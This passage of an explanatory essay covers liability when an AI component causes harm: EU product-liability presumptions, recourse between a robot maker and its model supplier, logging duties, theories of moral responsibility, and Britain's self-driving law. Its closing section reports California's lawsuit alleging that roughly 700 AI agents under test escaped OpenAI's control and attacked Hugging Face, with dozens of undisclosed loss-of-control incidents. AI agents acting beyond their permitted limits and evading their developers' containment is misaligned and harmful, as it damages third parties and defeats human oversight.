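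To get evidence from the maker, the pedestrian must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, perhaps with a video of the collision and a medical report. The court must then order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. The maker may have to compile a new document from its existing records.

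If she still cannot prove her case, the court has to presume part of it in some situations:

| What she can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary or foreseeable use | The robot was defective |
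| The robot was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The drafters' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A court might also find an obvious malfunction when a robot drives into someone standing still in daylight, but probably not when it hits a person stepping out from behind a van.

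The presumption for excessively difficult cases matters most for learned components. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) studied hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They found that even if the defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs, an expert could still find it very difficult to prove the cause. This is because a learned model relies on statistical patterns instead of causal relationships, its workings are opaque, it can behave unpredictably in new situations and it may keep learning. They concluded that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof.

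The pedestrian has to argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove this or explain how the model works. She then needs to show only that a defect is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The directive gives no figure for "likely". A probability of 90% would surely be enough, and 55% may also be enough.

Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". This could help victims there, but it may be unlawful, because the directive generally bars countries from adopting stricter or weaker rules than its own.

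### How the maker can recover the money

The maker cannot defeat the pedestrian's claim by blaming the perception model, since it is liable for defective components that it built into the robot. Its contract with the supplier cannot reduce what it owes her either. She may also sue the supplier, but she then has to prove that the model itself was defective and made the robot defective, so the maker is easier to sue unless it is bankrupt. If both companies are liable, they are liable jointly and severally, meaning she can demand the full sum from either but collect it only once.

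Suppose the maker pays her €60,000. The directive entitles the maker to seek repayment (recourse) from other companies liable for the same damage, but national law determines the procedure and each company's share. The maker now has to show that the perception model was defective and contributed to the accident, which the pedestrian did not have to do. It probably cannot use the presumptions, because the directive provides them for people claiming compensation for their injuries. If the court requires a high degree of probability, 55% will not be enough, and the maker will bear the whole cost.

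The maker may have a better claim for breach of contract. If the contract allows the model to miss 7% of pedestrians and tests on similar images show that it misses 20%, the maker can prove the breach without relying on the directive. To recover the €60,000, it would still have to connect the breach to this accident. Companies can prepare for such a dispute by agreeing on access to a working copy of the model and on a formula for their shares, as the suppliers of the emergency brake could.

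Under the directive, the supplier is not liable if it proves that the robot's defect came from its design or the maker's instructions. Suppose the maker specified the 7% limit and decided against a second sensor that would have caught most of the missed pedestrians. The supplier delivered what the maker ordered, and could argue that the design made the robot unsafe. To prove this, the supplier would need a record of who chose the limit and why.

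A software supplier with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million can ask the maker to waive recourse in their contract, so that the supplier would not have to repay the maker anything. The drafters wanted to protect innovation in small software firms, and they argue that the maker is liable for the whole product anyway. Even with a waiver, the pedestrian could still sue the supplier directly.

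### The assurance record as evidence

The maker's assurance record is likely to be among the documents that a court orders it to disclose. The same entry can help different parties in the two disputes:

| Entry in the record | Pedestrian against maker | Maker against supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The maker accepted a 7% miss rate and explained why the robot would still stop in time | Helps the maker if the explanation is sound, and the pedestrian if it is not | Helps the supplier if the model met the limit |
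| The supplier did not test the model on people with crutches | Helps the pedestrian if she was using crutches | Helps the maker if the contract required such tests |
| One of the maker's engineers doubted the model in low sun, and nobody answered the doubt | Helps the pedestrian if the sun was low | Helps the supplier if the maker never passed the doubt on |
| The log shows that the model detected the pedestrian and the planner drove on | Helps the pedestrian | Helps the supplier |

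Even an excellent safety case is less useful to the maker under European product liability law than in a negligence dispute, because the maker is liable for a defective robot however careful its engineers were. The safety case can still help show that the robot met mandatory safety rules, or that engineers had tested it successfully in the conditions of the accident.

In most countries the maker can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the robot was within its control. The engineer's doubt about low sun would make this very hard to argue. Leaving the doubt out of the record would not establish the defence, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the maker knew. Companies therefore gain less from not recording doubts than they might expect, although an unrecorded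 doubt is harder for the pedestrian to find. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

Under the directive, releasing an improved version does not on its own make the earlier one defective, so the maker can correct the perception model the week after the accident without admitting a defect. A court may consider a recall, but a recall does not create a presumption of defectiveness. If the maker replays the accident with the corrected model and the robot stops, the result could still be good evidence of what went wrong, and the court may order the maker to disclose it.

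### What the AI Act requires of logs

The record will be of little use without a log of the accident itself. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. The companies that supply and use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

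The logging duty also affects the burden of proof. Under the product liability directive, courts are meant to presume a defect if a product lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. If the robot's perception model is high-risk because it is a safety component in a regulated product, the AI Act's logging duty starts only in August 2028, so it will not cover a robot sold in 2027. The maker might sell that robot without a recorder and avoid the presumption, unless another law required one. A court also could not penalise the maker for failing to disclose a log that never existed, because the maker has to disclose only evidence it has.

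Even a required log may be deleted before the pedestrian sues. She has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about her injury, the defect and the company responsible, but the minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. If she consults a lawyer after a year, the maker may have lawfully deleted the log. She could still argue that proof has become excessively difficult, but she would do better to ask the maker soon after the accident to preserve the log.

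### Many hands, responsibility gaps and blamed operators

Compensating the victim does not settle who is morally responsible for the robot's behaviour. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands, a term she took from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to a system, each may have done so little, or known so little about the rest, that nobody seems to deserve the blame. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software, its lack of hardware safeguards and the handling of early complaints all contributed.

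Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a different difficulty. It seems fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can understand and control what it does. If a machine changes its behaviour by learning after its sale, its programmers and users may be unable to predict what it will do. In such a responsibility gap, even a complete record of everyone's decisions might not reveal anyone to blame, whereas the problem of many hands may involve several blameworthy people whom an investigator cannot single out.

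In practice, a human operator often takes the blame anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared operators to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish discussed the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, in which operators had to take over from automated systems that gave them confusing information. The Tempe operator has since become a standard example.

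The directive deals with the compensation side of all three problems. Because liability is joint, the victim does not have to work out how responsibility divides among the many hands. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm, which removes most of the financial consequences of Matthias's gap. Carelessness by someone else, such as a remote operator, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The drafters also treat lapses of concentration as part of the foreseeable use of machinery, so a manufacturer cannot assume that its operators will always be attentive. But this does not prevent a prosecutor from charging the operator, and Matthias could reply that making a company pay does not show that anyone did wrong. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software but insisted that compensation is no substitute for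 accountability.

When many people contribute to a system, one response is to decide before an accident who has to do what. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing five kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility means having the duties that come with a job. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, legal responsibility means being liable, and moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. Capacity responsibility means having the mental ability to be held responsible, which they assume machines lack.

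They illustrate the difference with a database of over 100,000 road-sign images, some of them mislabelled. Its curators never intended it for safety-critical tasks. If a car trained on the images misses a stop sign, the curators are causally responsible, but it may be fairer to blame the engineers who chose an unsuitable source.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues mapped the 17 main findings of the Tempe investigation to roles. By their reading, 11 described causes of the death: six concerned Uber, three concerned regulators and lawmakers, one concerned the operator, and one concerned the pedestrian. They knew of no specific legal duty that Uber had broken in any of its six. When they wrote, only the operator faced legal action, and Uber's settlement with the victim's family meant no court had tested the company's liability. A count of findings does not measure how much each one contributed, but it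 shows how responsibility can concentrate on the one role with clear duties.

They also drew a bow-tie diagram of the safety barriers, and found that it left out the regulators and the directors who were pressing for results. They therefore propose a safety case whose top claim is that engineers have identified every role connected with the causes of a risk, where possible, and have reduced each role's contribution to an acceptable level. For the delivery robot, part of such a map might look like this:

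| Role | Duty before any accident | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's data engineers | Check that the training images suit a robot among pedestrians | Checks on a sample of labels |
| Maker's safety engineers | Justify the accepted miss rate | A signed analysis with its assumptions |
| Maker's managers | Decide how many robots one person can supervise | Tests of operators' reaction times |
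| Remote operator | Answer the robot's requests within an agreed time | A log of requests and answers |

The map makes it easier to notice when one role passes a risk to another. If managers raise the number of robots per operator from five to twenty, the operator's duty stays the same but becomes much harder to perform. After an accident, an investigator could find that decision and the tests behind it, not only the operator's late answer. Ryan Conmy and colleagues accept that a company cannot document every decision that affects safety, and a manufacturer has little influence over a regulator's duties. A company could also draw the map in its own favour, as it could with a list of duties for its machines.

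### Britain's authorised companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company responsible for how each self-driving car behaves. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it is safe enough to drive itself and a company takes on this role, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. The company must ensure the car continues to meet the conditions of its authorisation, and it can be fined or lose the authorisation if the car does not. If nobody in the car is in charge, a separate licensed operator oversees the journey. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

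A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself. That should protect many people from the blame Elish describes. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out, so a very short warning could put the blame back on them.

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible. The victim must show that the car caused the accident, but not that it was defective. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risks and, like the NTSB, do not aim to establish blame or liability. Engineers can therefore answer their questions with less fear that the report will decide a lawsuit, and the search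 for the responsible component can continue after the insurer has paid.

### Should the law bypass component attribution?

There is a strong case for letting victims claim compensation without naming the component that failed. The pedestrian gets her money sooner and avoids paying experts to examine the model. Some failures also have no faulty component, so requiring her to name one would leave her with nothing. The maker is in a much better position to bear the cost, because it chose the suppliers, set the limits, combined the parts and can buy insurance. Since it pays no matter which part fails, it also has a reason to check the connections between parts, which perhaps no supplier feels responsible for.

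The main objection is that the supplier at fault may have too little incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose a supplier's perception model causes injuries that cost €1 million a year, and robot makers recover 30% of that from the supplier. A €200,000 testing programme would halve the injuries and save €500,000 overall, but the supplier would save only €150,000, so it has no financial reason to run the tests. The makers, who pay the other €700,000, would save €350,000. They could pay for the tests or demand them in the next contract, but only if they know that the model is causing the injuries.

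The objection is therefore weaker against a law that only spares the victim from identifying the faulty component than against one under which nobody has to identify it. Under the EU's directive, component attribution still matters in the dispute between companies, but that dispute may never happen. The maker and supplier may settle, the contract may waive recourse, or the sum may be too small to justify hiring an expert. If a company pays €60,000 and investigates no further, the same model may remain in a thousand other robots. Separate safety investigations like Britain's can fill some of this gap if the inspectors have enough staff to look at more than the worst accidents.

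A government can also sue over a company's safeguards without attributing the harm to any component. California did this on 16 November 2026 after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents lasting roughly two and a half days. The state accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

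California's argument rests on what OpenAI did to contain and monitor its agents, so the state may not need to establish which of the 700 agents did what. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It wants court orders to change the company's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any resulting profits. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

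California's suit differs in kind from the pedestrian's claim. The directive entitles only individual people to compensation, for injuries, damaged property and lost private data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it even in Europe. California is trying to change how OpenAI works, so it needs to know which safeguards failed. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI made this harder by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Without that information, a court could order better general monitoring but would have difficulty specifying what OpenAI has to repair.
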